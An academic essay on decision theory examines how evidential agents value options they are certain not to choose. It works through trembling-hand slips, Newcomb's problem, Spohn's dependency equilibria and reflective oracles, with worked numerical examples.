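Alexander Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers the reply that we are imperfect, so there is always some chance that we will take the worse option. He isn't satisfied with it, because even a quite imperfect person may have no chance of choosing a year of torture over a donut, yet she is surely rational to take the donut.

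Pruss's other objection concerns a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. People usually take the theorem to show that, under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has at least as high an expected value as one made with less. This is false of imperfect agents, since a patient who panics at bad test results might choose better without seeing them. To interpret the theorem, we therefore need to make sense of an agent that is certain to maximize expected utility and so gives credence 0 to every inferior option. Pruss thinks the theorem can probably be extended to the limit of agents that become less and less imperfect, but he would prefer not to need this.

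The limit does answer the donut example. The agent can remain certain that she won't choose the torture. She only has to consider versions of herself who are slightly more likely to slip, work out the torture's expected utility for them, and find the limit of those values as the chance of a slip goes to zero. But she then needs a reason to care about their credences.

Selten and Ulrike Leopold gave a reason for allowing slips in 1982, as van Damme reports. A rational player won't make an inferior move, so asking what would happen if she did is a counterfactual question. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed answering such questions by looking at the most similar world in which the supposition is true. Selten and Leopold instead slightly change a parameter of the model, which can be the chance of a slip. This is a good reason for a game theorist but an awkward one for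 an evidential agent, because asking what would have happened is the kind of supposition causal theorists use.

### When the predictor foresees only the choice

The awkwardness shows up in Newcomb's problem. The calculations below apply Selten's idea to that problem, which he wasn't discussing, so the figures and the proof are not his.

Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will choose and is right 99% of the time, but can't foresee slips. Consider 10,000 agents who all choose two boxes, each with a 1% chance of slipping. The predictor fills the opaque box for about 100 of them by mistake. About 100 agents slip and take one box, and since the slips have nothing to do with the forecasts, only one of those 100 on average finds a million dollars. One-boxing is therefore worth $10,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, so an agent certain that it will choose two boxes is content with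 its choice.

If 10,000 agents choose one box, the predictor fills the box for 9,900 of them. About 100 agents slip and take both boxes, and 99 of those find a million dollars as well as the thousand. So for an agent certain that it will choose one box, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. The agent therefore switches to two-boxing, and once it is certain that it will choose two boxes, it has no reason to switch back.

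These are exactly the causal expected utilities from the original problem. The result is general. Let the states S be ways the world might be that the agent's act doesn't influence, and suppose the agent is certain which option it will choose. Let t(A) be the chance that it ends up taking option A, whether on purpose or by a slip. If slips are independent of the state, t(A) is the same in every state, so

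- P_e(S and A) = P(S) × t(A)
- P_e(A) = the sum of P(S) × t(A) over all states = t(A)
- P_e(S given A) = P(S) × t(A) / t(A) = P(S)

With independent slips, evidential and causal decision theory use the same weights for the states, so they agree on the value of every option. The chance of a slip cancels before we take the limit, so making slips rarer doesn't change this.

The independence constraint on Popper functions had the same effect, but a theorist had to impose it. Independence is harder to dismiss here because it follows from a plausible account of what a slip is.

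The proof assumes that the agent is certain what it will choose. If an agent that is still deliberating takes both boxes, it may have chosen to, or it may have chosen one box and slipped. The table gives the values for such an agent when the chance of a slip is 1%.

| Credence that it will choose one box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 980,200 | 20,800 |
| 0.99 | 989,900 | 501,000 |
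| 0.9999 | 989,999 | 981,392 |
| 0.999999 | 990,000 | 990,903 |
| 1 | 990,000 | 991,000 |

An undecided agent strongly favors one-boxing, because if it took both boxes, it would almost certainly have chosen to, and the predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the opaque box empty. As the agent becomes surer that it will choose one box, a slip becomes the more likely explanation for taking both, and a slip is no evidence that the opaque box is empty. Two-boxing becomes the better option when the agent's credence that it will choose two boxes falls below about one in 100,000, a thousandth of the one-in-100 chance of a slip.

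The value of two-boxing therefore depends on whether the chance of a slip or the agent's doubt about its choice goes to 0 first. Two-boxing is worth 11,000 if the chance of a slip vanishes while the agent still has some doubt, and 991,000 if the agent becomes certain first. Selten's method gives the second value, since it takes the choice as given and then adds the slips. An agent that adjusts its credences gradually, as in Skyrms's account of deliberation, never reaches the bottom row. It settles near the point where the two options are equally good, almost certain that it will choose one box.

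### When the predictor foresees the slip as well

Now suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, slips included, perhaps from a detailed brain scan that already shows the coming lapse. Of the 10,000 agents who choose two boxes, 100 slip and take one, and the predictor foresees this for 99 of them and fills the box, so one-boxing is worth 990,000. The other 9,900 agents take both boxes, and 99 of them find the million, so two-boxing is worth 11,000. An agent certain it will choose two boxes therefore changes its mind. An agent certain it will choose one box doesn't, because its slips into two-boxing would be worth only 11,000.

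The proof no longer applies because these slips aren't independent of the state. Of the agents who chose two boxes, 198 have a full box, and 99 of them slip. The other 9,802 have an empty box, and only one of them slips. As the chance of a slip shrinks, slips remain far more likely when the box is full, so the difference between the two theories doesn't disappear in the limit. Slips can also be correlated with what other people do, which matters in games.

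The predictor's record may not show which kind of predictor it is. If people slip once in a million games, a record of 10,000 games will probably contain no slips, and both kinds of predictor will have been right in 99% of them. The agent therefore has to rely on what it knows about how the predictor works. As with a Popper function, very little trust in the predictor is enough. An agent certain to two-box changes its mind if it thinks the predictor foresees slightly more than one slip in a thousand.

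### Mistakes and signals

A slip in carrying out its choice is only one possible reason for an agent to perform an act it was certain it wouldn't perform. It might also have made a reasoning error or been wrong about what it wanted. Game theorists have long disputed what to infer from such an act, although they usually discuss what one player should infer about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes that question from how a player should react to learning that she herself didn't choose rationally.

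A game adapted from van Damme's survey illustrates the dispute. Ben can take 4 dollars and end the game, or pass the move to Ann. If he passes, Ann can stop, which gives her 2 dollars and Ben 3, or continue. If she continues, Ben either gives Ann 3 dollars and himself 1, or leaves them both with nothing. Passing is a mistake whatever Ann does, since it gets Ben at most 3 dollars.

Suppose Ben passes. On Selten's view, Ben's hand slipped, and slips at different moves are independent, so Ann should still expect him to prefer 1 dollar to nothing. She therefore continues and expects 3 dollars. But she might instead conclude that Ben doesn't care about money, or dislikes her. Continuing is better than stopping only if she is more than two thirds sure that he will take the 1 dollar.

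Van Damme finds no convincing argument that Ann must keep believing that Ben is rational. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, believes it is now generally accepted that rational players wouldn't necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone has deviated from them. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* grants that attributing every deviation to the trembles of otherwise perfectly rational players is logically consistent, but questions whether it is realistic.

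Even a tiny doubt about Ben can have a large effect. Suppose he can take only 2 dollars at the start instead of 4, and Ann thinks there is a very small chance that he wants to minimize her payoff. In van Damme's analysis, Ann then stops half the time if Ben passes, however small that chance is. Ben seldom passes if he wants money, so once he has passed, he is no longer unlikely to be hostile.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens suggested that a theory needn't specify what Ann should do. In the version where Ben can take 4 dollars, it can specify only that he takes them, because he does so whatever he expects of her. In the version with 2 dollars, it can specify that he takes them provided that Ann would stop at most half the time. One could similarly leave open the values of an evidential agent's rejected options, and require only that none be valued above the option it chooses. This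 would be fine for a person who has chosen the 10, but the requirement would also be met by an agent that takes the 5 and values the 10 at less than 5.

Other game theorists read deviations as signals wherever they can, an approach known as forward induction. Suppose Ann turns down a sure 2 dollars to play a game that could give her 3 dollars or 1, depending on how she and Ben coordinate. Ben can infer that she is aiming for the 3, and he should play accordingly. If her hand had slipped, he couldn't infer anything about her plans. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) show that arbitrarily small disagreements about which contingencies are possible can change how people interpret a move, to the point where "anything goes".

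### What the agent would learn about itself

An evidential agent faces the same question about its own acts when an option leads to a further choice. Suppose the agent can either take a 5 dollar bill or open a drawer and then take either a 10 dollar bill or an empty envelope. It is certain that it will take the 5. If its slips are independent, opening the drawer by mistake is no evidence about its next move, so it expects to take the 10, and opening the drawer is worth 10 in the limit as the probability of a slip goes to zero. But whatever made it open the drawer might also make it take the envelope. If the agent's probability of taking the envelope given that it opens the drawer is c, opening the drawer is worth 10(1 − c), and the agent prefers the 5 if c is more than one half.

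Van Damme reports that Binmore criticized Selten's assumption on these grounds, since in some contexts it is more natural for a player's mistakes to be correlated. Roger Myerson argued that people try harder to avoid serious mistakes, so these should be much rarer than minor ones. That would help the agent here, because taking an empty envelope when there is a 10 dollar bill beside it is a serious mistake.

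In quasi-perfect equilibrium, a concept from game theory, each player allows for other players' slips but not her own. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this odd. If mistakes are possible, a player who can secure her favorite payoff now shouldn't delay and risk a mistake later. An evidential agent has a further reason to reject this approach. If it allows for slips only by others, its credence in the options it has rejected is 0 again.

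In Newcomb's problem, what the agent should expect to find in the box depends on why it deviates from its choice. Suppose again that it is certain it will choose two boxes, and that the predictor works by reconstructing people's reasoning and preferences. If the agent took one box because its hand slipped, the predictor wouldn't have foreseen this, and the box is probably empty. If the agent had made an error in its reasoning, or cared less about the thousand dollars than it thought, the predictor would probably have noticed and filled the box. The value of one-boxing is the average over these explanations, weighted by their probability. The agent therefore takes one box unless it is about 99.9% sure that only an unforeseen slip could make it do so. Evidential decision theory collapses into causal decision theory here only if the agent is nearly certain about the cause of an act it never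 expects to perform.

Allowing for other explanations can also lead the agent astray. Suppose a diner gets 6 units of enjoyment from steak and 2 from fish, and is certain that she will order the steak. She thinks that if she ordered the fish, it would probably be because her tastes had changed without her noticing, in which case she would get 8 units from it. If her credence in this explanation is g, ordering fish is worth 2 + 6g. When g is above two thirds, this is more than 6, so she orders the fish. But her tastes haven't changed, and she gets 2. If she had noticed that this reasoning led her to the fish, she could no longer have treated ordering it as a sign that her tastes had changed. Its value would then have fallen back to 2, leaving her unable to settle on either dish.

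### Damage by a cosmic ray

Another example, from online discussions of decision theory, is an agent that thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and the damage is worth −1,000. The evidential value of going right is then −1,010 and its causal value is about −10, so the agent should go left on either measure.

Suppose going right also earns a reward of 12, which makes the right path worth 2. An undamaged agent should go right. But if the agent still thinks only damage could make it go right, it values going right at 2 − 1,000 = −998 and goes left. If it instead expects to go right, doing so is no sign of damage. With a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a ray, it values going right at 2 − 0.001 = 1.999 and goes right. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as in the five-and-ten problem.

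Slips were supposed to get rid of the bad one. Let r be the chance that a ray damages the agent and sends it right, and let s be the chance that an undamaged agent goes right by a slip. For an agent that has chosen to go left, the value of going right is approximately

2 − 1,000 × r/(r + s)

If r is one in a million and s is one in a hundred, the value of going right is about 1.9, so the agent changes its mind and goes right. If s is instead one in a billion, almost every agent on the right path has been hit by a ray, and the value is about −997. With r at one in a million, the agent goes right only if s is more than about one in 2,000. Selten's limit, which makes slips vanish, therefore leads to the wrong answer if the chance of a ray stays fixed. It gives the right answer only if the chance of a ray shrinks much faster than the chance of a slip, and nothing guarantees that. The agent could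 keep s large by occasionally going right on purpose, but those choices would be experiments, not slips.

The agent's credences are accurate, so it is hard to blame them instead of evidential decision theory for this. The agent predicts that it will go left, and it does. It also believes that nearly everyone who goes right has been damaged, which is true as long as agents like it keep going left.

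## What if the chances of deviating are correlated with what others do?

When the predictor foresees slips, an agent that takes one box by mistake will probably find the million. The same kind of correlation can arise with another person who predicts nothing. If whatever would make the agent deviate from its choice would probably make the other person deviate too, the value of a rejected option depends on what the other person would be doing if the agent deviated.

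### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police are holding Ann and Ben in separate cells. Each can keep quiet ("cooperate") or give evidence against the other ("defect"), and neither knows what the other is doing. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses the following payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
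| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, so a causal agent defects. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, since in every other outcome someone would gain by changing only their own choice.

An evidential agent may cooperate for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will choose the same act as her with probability q, whichever act she chooses. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q, so she cooperates if q is above 3/4.

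Now suppose Ann is certain that both of them will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2, and the value of defecting is 0/0, which is undefined. If each player has an independent 1% chance of slipping, cooperating is worth 1.98 and defecting is worth 2.98, so Ann defects. She will cooperate only if her defecting would be strong enough evidence that Ben defects too. Let m be the probability that he defects given that she does. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2m, which is at most 2 only if m is at least one half. So Ann will cooperate only if she thinks a joint deviation is at least as likely as a deviation by her alone.

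### Dependency equilibria

Spohn proposed an equilibrium concept that allows for such beliefs. Standard game theory recommends defecting even when two fully rational players meet many times, if they know how many times and know enough about each other's rationality. He finds this "highly disconcerting" and thinks it should be fixed in the one-shot case. The idea had occurred to him 24 years earlier, but he put it aside because he doubted it made sense.

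A joint distribution assigns a probability to each combination of the players' acts. In Spohn's first definition, it is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with positive probability has a conditional expected utility at least as high as that of every alternative. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Whichever act one player chooses, the other matches it with probability 3/4, so cooperating and defecting both have a conditional expected utility of 1.5, and neither player has a reason to prefer one to the other.

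Spohn points out that the definition fails when an alternative has probability 0, as defecting does when both players are certain to cooperate. He therefore uses sequences of distributions that converge to the original one and give every combination of acts a positive probability. The original distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for some such sequence, every act with positive probability in the original distribution is worth at least as much in the limit as every alternative.

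To check mutual cooperation, let mutual defection have probability d and each mixed outcome d², and give the rest to mutual cooperation. Then

V(cooperate) = 2(1 − d − 2d²) / (1 − d − d²)

V(defect) = (3d² + d) / (d² + d) = (1 + 3d) / (1 + d)

| d | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9775 | 1.1818 |
| 0.01 | 1.9998 | 1.0198 |
| Limit as d goes to 0 | 2 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. But the value of 1 for defecting comes from making a joint deviation far more likely than a deviation by one player. Other sequences also end in certainty that both cooperate:

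| Probability that both defect | Probability of each mixed outcome | Value of defecting in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| d | d² | 1 |
| d | d | 2 |
| d² | d | 3 |

Cooperating is worth 2 in the limit of every sequence, so only the sequence in the last row would lead Ann to defect. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist. It shows that two evidential agents could be content to cooperate, given the right beliefs about options that neither will choose, but it gives them no reason to hold those beliefs.

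Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too, like every Nash equilibrium. In some other dependency equilibria, the players have unequal expected utilities. If mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and Ann defecting while Ben cooperates each have probability one third, cooperating and defecting both have an expected utility of 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben.

### The evidential equilibrium of 2015

The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a May 2015 workshop at Stanford that lists Jessica Taylor and five others as participants, defines nearly the same concept. Its "evidential equilibrium" is a limit of approximate equilibria in which the conditional probabilities are defined. In its Prisoner's Dilemma example, both players defect with a small probability and otherwise both cooperate. The outcomes in which only one player defects have probability 0, but the conditional probabilities are still defined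 because each act has a positive probability. Cooperating is worth exactly 2 and defecting exactly 1.

A reader pointed out in the comments that this definition excludes very little. Suppose that, for each other act Ann could choose, Ben has an act that would leave her no better off than she is in a given outcome. We can then pair each of her alternatives with such an act, give each pair a tiny probability, and give the rest to the original outcome. Ann now expects no gain from any deviation, and the same can be done for Ben.

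The report's author replied that the definition was probably wrong and suggested a stricter one, in which each distribution in the sequence gives every outcome a positive probability and each player maximizes evidential expected utility in every distribution. Since every act then has positive probability, all of a player's acts must be equally good. The author expected mutual cooperation to pass this test too, and Spohn's examples confirm it. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.98505, both defect with probability 0.00505, and each mixed outcome has probability 0.00495. Both acts are then worth 1.99, and similar distributions bring the value arbitrarily close to 2. The author later added that the stricter definition also seemed wrong, and wondered whether something closer to Selten's approach, with a sequence of slightly perturbed games, would work.

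### Bounds on the value of a rejected act

*Two Notions of Best Response* sets out a simpler, single-agent version of the reader's argument. It gives each act a lower and an upper bound on its expected utility. If the act has positive probability, both bounds equal its conditional expected utility. If it has probability 0, the bounds are its worst and best payoffs, which are also the limits on the value that a Popper function can give it. An act is an evidential best response if its upper bound is at least as high as every other act's lower bound. Equivalently, some infinitesimal change in the agent's credences gives every act a defined value and leaves this act no worse than the others.

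| The agent is certain that | Value of the act it expects to choose | Bounds on the other act |
|---|---|---|
| It will take the 5, and the 10 may be a fake | 5 | 0 and 10 |
| It will take both boxes | 11,000 | 0 and 1,000,000 |
| It will take one box | 990,000 | 1,000 and 1,001,000 |
| Both prisoners will cooperate | 2 | 1 and 3 |

In every row, both acts are best responses. An agent that is certain of its choice fails this test only if some other act, such as taking a 10 that couldn't be a fake, would certainly have brought it more.

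### What each player could guarantee

With two players, the lower bounds lead to a condition on outcomes. A player's guarantee is the highest payoff she can be sure of, whatever the other does. Each of her acts has a worst payoff, and her guarantee is the largest of these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guarantee is 1, because defecting never brings less than 1 and cooperating can bring 0.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in a later paper, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, that no dependency equilibrium gives a player an expected utility below her guarantee. The act that secures the guarantee is worth at least that much under any correlation, so a player who expected less would prefer that act. The outcome in which Ann cooperates and Ben defects is therefore not a dependency equilibrium, since Ann gets 0, which is below her guarantee.

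If each player has two acts, then conversely any pure outcome that gives both players at least their guarantees is a dependency equilibrium. To prove this, we assign probability d² to both players deviating. We assign probability d to Ann deviating alone if that is worse for her than deviating together with Ben, and d³ otherwise. We do the same for Ben. As d goes to 0, the value of each player's rejected act approaches its worst payoff, which is no higher than the player's guarantee and so no higher than what the player already gets. We can do this for both players at once because, in the limit, the probability that Ann deviates alone affects only the value of her rejected act, and likewise for Ben.

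The argument still works if one of the two players has more than two acts, but it can fail if both have three. Spohn and colleagues say that meeting the guarantees isn't sufficient in general. The example they print doesn't show this, because it contains outcomes that pay both players −1, and putting enough weight on those makes the outcome in question an equilibrium after all. A modified game does show it:

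| | Ben: A | Ben: B | Ben: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Ann: B | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Ann: C | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

When both players choose A, each gets 2, which is well above the 0 that any act guarantees. But a player who deviates alone gets 3, and two players who deviate together get 5 between them, an average of 2.5. However we distribute the tiny probabilities of deviating, the average payoff of all deviators is therefore at least 2.5. So at least one of the four rejected acts must have an expected utility of 2.5 or more, and the player who could choose it will prefer it to A.

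Each player could still individually have beliefs that make A attractive. Ann could think that Ben would choose B if she chose B and C if she chose C, which would leave her with 0 either way. Ben could have similar beliefs. But no single joint distribution fits both players' beliefs, and Spohn's concept requires them to share one. This requirement restricts correlations, but it has no effect in two-by-two games or on a lone agent choosing between bills, who has nobody to share a distribution with.

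### How much the condition lets in

The condition agrees with the fifth observation in Spohn's 2007 paper, that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. The proof mixes a small chance of Nash play into the outcome. Given that a player deviates from the outcome, everyone must be following the Nash equilibrium, where no act is worth more to her than the equilibrium payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produces the workshop's example, in which there is a small chance that both players defect, and otherwise both cooperate. Spohn and colleagues extend the result to outcomes at least as good for everyone as any dependency equilibrium. These results hold for any number of acts, but the guarantee condition admits more outcomes in two-by-two games.

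| Game | Payoffs, row by row | Guarantees | Pure outcomes that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2,2 and 0,3; 3,0 and 1,1 | 1 and 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| Hawk and Dove | 6,6 and 2,7; 7,2 and 0,0 | 2 and 2 | All but 0,0 |
| Hi-Lo | 2,2 and 0,0; 0,0 and 1,1 | 0 and 0 | All four |
| Ultimatum | 3,1 and 0,0; 2,2 and 0,0 | 0 and 1 | 3,1 and 2,2 |
| Matching Pennies | 1,0 and 0,1; 0,1 and 1,0 | 0 and 0 | All four |

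In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes to split 4 dollars either 3 to 1 or evenly, and Ben accepts or refuses. The even split isn't a Nash equilibrium, because Ben would also accept the 3 to 1 split. It can be a dependency equilibrium, but only if Ann thinks Ben would refuse the unfair offer at least a third of the time. Spohn and colleagues see it as an advantage that dependency equilibria allow for fair division, which is common in experiments, without adding a concern for fairness to the players' utilities. They also say that in a fuller version of the game, every division of the money would be a dependency equilibrium.

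The results for Hi-Lo and Matching Pennies are less appealing. In Hi-Lo, two players who want to coordinate can be certain that they will fail. Each thinks that if she switched, the other would too, and they would miss each other again. In Matching Pennies, Ann wins if the two coins match. Ben may be certain that both will show heads and still have no reason to switch, because he thinks that if he showed tails, Ann would too. Spohn's 2007 paper omits this outcome. It also omits the two pure outcomes in which the players miss each other in Bach or Stravinsky, a coordination game in which they prefer different meeting places. But all of these outcomes satisfy his official definition, and the later paper includes the failures in Hi-Lo.

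Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, study such boundary cases with algebraic geometry. They require all of a player's acts to have equal value in the limit, whereas Spohn requires only that the rejected acts be no better. For two-by-two games, they show that some equilibria give every outcome positive probability and lie arbitrarily close to a given pure outcome if each player's payoff there is strictly between what she would get by deviating alone and what she would get if both deviated. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because its payoff of 2 is between the 3 from deviating alone and the 1 from mutual defection.

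Sometimes no probabilities make an agent's acts equally good. In Bach or Stravinsky, Ann gets 2 if they meet at her favorite place, and her other act never gives her more than 1, so this Nash equilibrium wouldn't count. Portakal and Windisch therefore allow the sequence to contain numbers that aren't probabilities. They then count unilateral defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an equilibrium, although the player who cooperates gets less than she could guarantee herself. This may be convenient for studying the geometry, but Spohn's definition describes an evidential agent better, because she can't have a negative credence and only needs her rejected options to be no better than the one she chooses.

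### Where the correlations could come from

Narrowing down the correlations requires asking what would produce them. Spohn admits that his equilibria look like "causal nonsense", since Ann's act would have to depend on Ben's and Ben's on Ann's. He answers with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation without direct causation can have a common cause. Ann's beliefs and desires cause her act, Ben's cause his, and their beliefs and desires may have a shared history. Spohn and colleagues give the example of two criminals who formed beliefs while working together for years and needn't give them up when the police separate them.

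This is a plausible reason for Ann to treat her act as evidence about Ben's while she is undecided. It is less helpful once she is certain that she will cooperate. Spohn says that the players are free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect. If Ann's defecting would be such a break, it would give her no evidence about Ben, and defecting would be worth 3. If it would show that their shared past had made them both less trusting than she thought, defecting might be worth close to 1. The history that explains why they both cooperate may not determine which of these would be true if she defected.

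According to the stronger mirror principle, two people in exactly the same decision situation act in the same way. If Ann is certain of this, and would remain certain whatever she did, she can rule out the mixed outcomes, so cooperating is worth 2 even when she expects both of them to defect. She therefore cooperates whatever she expected beforehand. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick, because it offers no theory of rationality from which cooperation would follow. The argument is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

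Past play is another possible source. Spohn and colleagues describe players who record how often each combination of acts has occurred and use those frequencies to predict each other. They ask why anyone would keep separate records of each player when the joint record contains more information. An example in *Two Notions of Best Response* suggests one reason. A wizard curses a player 80% of the time on even turns and 50% of the time on odd turns. Eating a toad, which she dislikes, protects her somewhat. Payoffs that reproduce the essay's figures are 1 without a curse and 0 with one if she doesn't eat the toad, and 0.9 without a curse and 0.1 with one if she does.

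On even turns, eating the toad is worth 0.26 and not eating it 0.2, so she almost always eats it. On odd turns both are worth 0.5, and she eats it half the time. Over 100 turns of each kind, she eats about 150 toads and gets 0.34 on average when she does. When she doesn't, she gets about 0.5, because almost all of those turns are odd. The combined record makes eating toads look like a mistake, although eating was at least as good on every turn. The correlation between eating toads and getting less disappears once she takes into account which kind of turn it is.

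A joint record also contains no data on acts that nobody has performed, so if Ann and Ben have always cooperated, they can't use it to find how often Ben defects when Ann does. The frequencies can support cooperation only if both have sometimes defected, mostly on the same occasions.

### Requiring the choice to be best along the way

Spohn's definition compares values only in the limit, so an act can be worse than its alternative at every step of the sequence and still equal it in the limit. Spohn and colleagues suggest that one might exclude this possibility, but they don't pursue the idea. Excluding it would make a difference in Hi-Lo. Suppose Ann is nearly certain to choose high and Ben to choose low, so they will probably fail to coordinate. Let g, h and k be the tiny probabilities that both choose high, that both choose low, and that Ann chooses low and Ben high.

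Choosing high is worth about 2g to Ann, and choosing low is worth h/(h + k), so she prefers high only if 2g is at least h/(h + k). Because h + k is tiny, this requires 2g to be much larger than h. Choosing low is worth about h to Ben, and choosing high is worth 2g/(g + k), so he prefers low only if h is much larger than 2g. These conditions can't both hold, so this failure to coordinate is no longer an equilibrium.

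The stricter requirement seems reasonable, since a player with small positive credences acts on those credences, not on their limit. Mutual cooperation satisfies it, because cooperating is worth more than defecting at every step when d is small. Ben's certain loss in Matching Pennies can also satisfy it. If the chance that Ann shows tails while Ben shows heads is about the same as the chance that both show tails, and the chance that Ben shows tails while Ann shows heads is far smaller than either, then Ben always prefers heads by a small margin.

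### Choosing among the equilibria

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses dependency equilibria to model cooperation between agents who can never interact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains distant agents who are very similar to us but have different goals. If our helping them is evidence that they help us, everyone could gain. Treutlein extends Spohn's concept to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances and who choose from a continuous range of acts. He proves that any outcome that makes some players better off than a Nash equilibrium of such a game, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium.

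This leaves the players with many possible compromises and no way to discuss them. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players would otherwise both defect, this solution is mutual cooperation. But he also finds that some groups of players could do better by abandoning the compromise together, and that it is unclear what counts as the outcome without a compromise when nobody bargains.

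Ann can use a bargaining solution to choose which outcome to aim for, but her reason for sticking to it still depends on the value of deviating. If she thinks distant agents would keep cooperating even if she stopped, she does better by stopping, however fair the compromise is.

### Blaming the mediator

One can also allow correlated deviations without treating the player's own choice as evidence. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of acts at random and privately tells each player her part. The distribution the mediator draws from is an equilibrium if each player does best by following her recommendation, given that the others follow theirs. Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, let the mediator make mistakes, so that every combination of recommendations has a positive probability. They then let the mistakes become rarer,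 and require every act that the mediator still recommends in the limit to be a best response at each step. They put no restriction on how the mistakes are correlated, because a single fault in the mediator can garble several messages at once.

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the opposite of Spohn's. Suppose the mediator uses the distribution from the worked example, with d = 0.01, and tells Ann to cooperate. She is then 99.99% sure that Ben will cooperate, so cooperating is worth 1.9998, as before. Her credence about Ben comes from the message, so it stays the same if she defects. Defecting is therefore worth 2.9998 instead of 1.0198. Huang and colleagues prove that their equilibria never include an act if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of acts, is sometimes better and never worse. This excludes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

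So correlated mistakes aren't enough to support cooperation. Ann must also regard her decision to defect as evidence about Ben, even after accounting for everything she knew when she made it. Spohn and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In a correlated equilibrium, a player asks whether she could gain by breaking the dependence between her act and the other players' acts, whereas in a dependency equilibrium she compares her acts while keeping that dependence in place.

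Huang and colleagues also show how much depends on the relative likelihood of joint and single mistakes. Roger Myerson's acceptable correlated equilibrium, from 1986, lets players' mistakes be correlated but makes a mistake by several players infinitely less likely than a mistake by fewer. In a three-player game of Myerson's, Carl can go in or stay out. If he stays out, Ann and Ben get 3 each and Carl gets 1, whatever Ann and Ben do. Suppose the mediator recommends that Carl stay out and that Ann and Ben each choose an act called y. Ben's act matters only if Carl goes in by mistake. If Carl does so and Ann chooses y, Ben gets 0 from y and 3 from another act, z. If Ann mistakenly chooses z, Ben gets 3 from y.

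On Myerson's ordering, if Carl has made a mistake, Ann almost certainly has not, so Ben would rather choose z than follow the recommendation. Huang and colleagues instead assign seven tiny units of probability to a simultaneous mistake by Ann and Carl and three to a mistake by Carl alone, which makes following the recommendation a best response for everyone. An evidential player who adopted Myerson's ordering in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be almost certain, given that she defected, that Ben had cooperated. Defecting would be worth 3 to her and cooperating 2, so she would defect.

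## Can an agent that reasons about its own program find the value by a limit?

Selten and Spohn both start from sequences of credences that a theorist writes down. An evidential program that knows its own code has to find its credences itself, and it gets stuck in a loop if it tries to simulate its world. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor avoids this loop by giving the program an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do. Taylor then uses a limit to settle the oracle's answers about acts that the program never performs.

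### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies. Suppose Ann and Ben are deterministic programs that know each other's code, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ben can predict that Ann will show heads, he shows tails. But if Ann can predict that, she shows tails too, which contradicts Ben's prediction. A device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that use the device.

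Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program asks it whether some program M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. An oracle that meets these conditions is called reflective.

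Paradoxes are avoided because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly p. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the conditions for all such programs at once, as long as the programs are certain to halt.

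A causal agent can use this oracle to choose an act. Suppose act 0 pays 20 dollars, which has a utility of 1 for the agent, and act 1 pays 15 dollars, which has a utility of 0.75. The agent writes a small program that returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers no, so the agent chooses act 0. In general, the probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. If several such agents are in the same world, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle.

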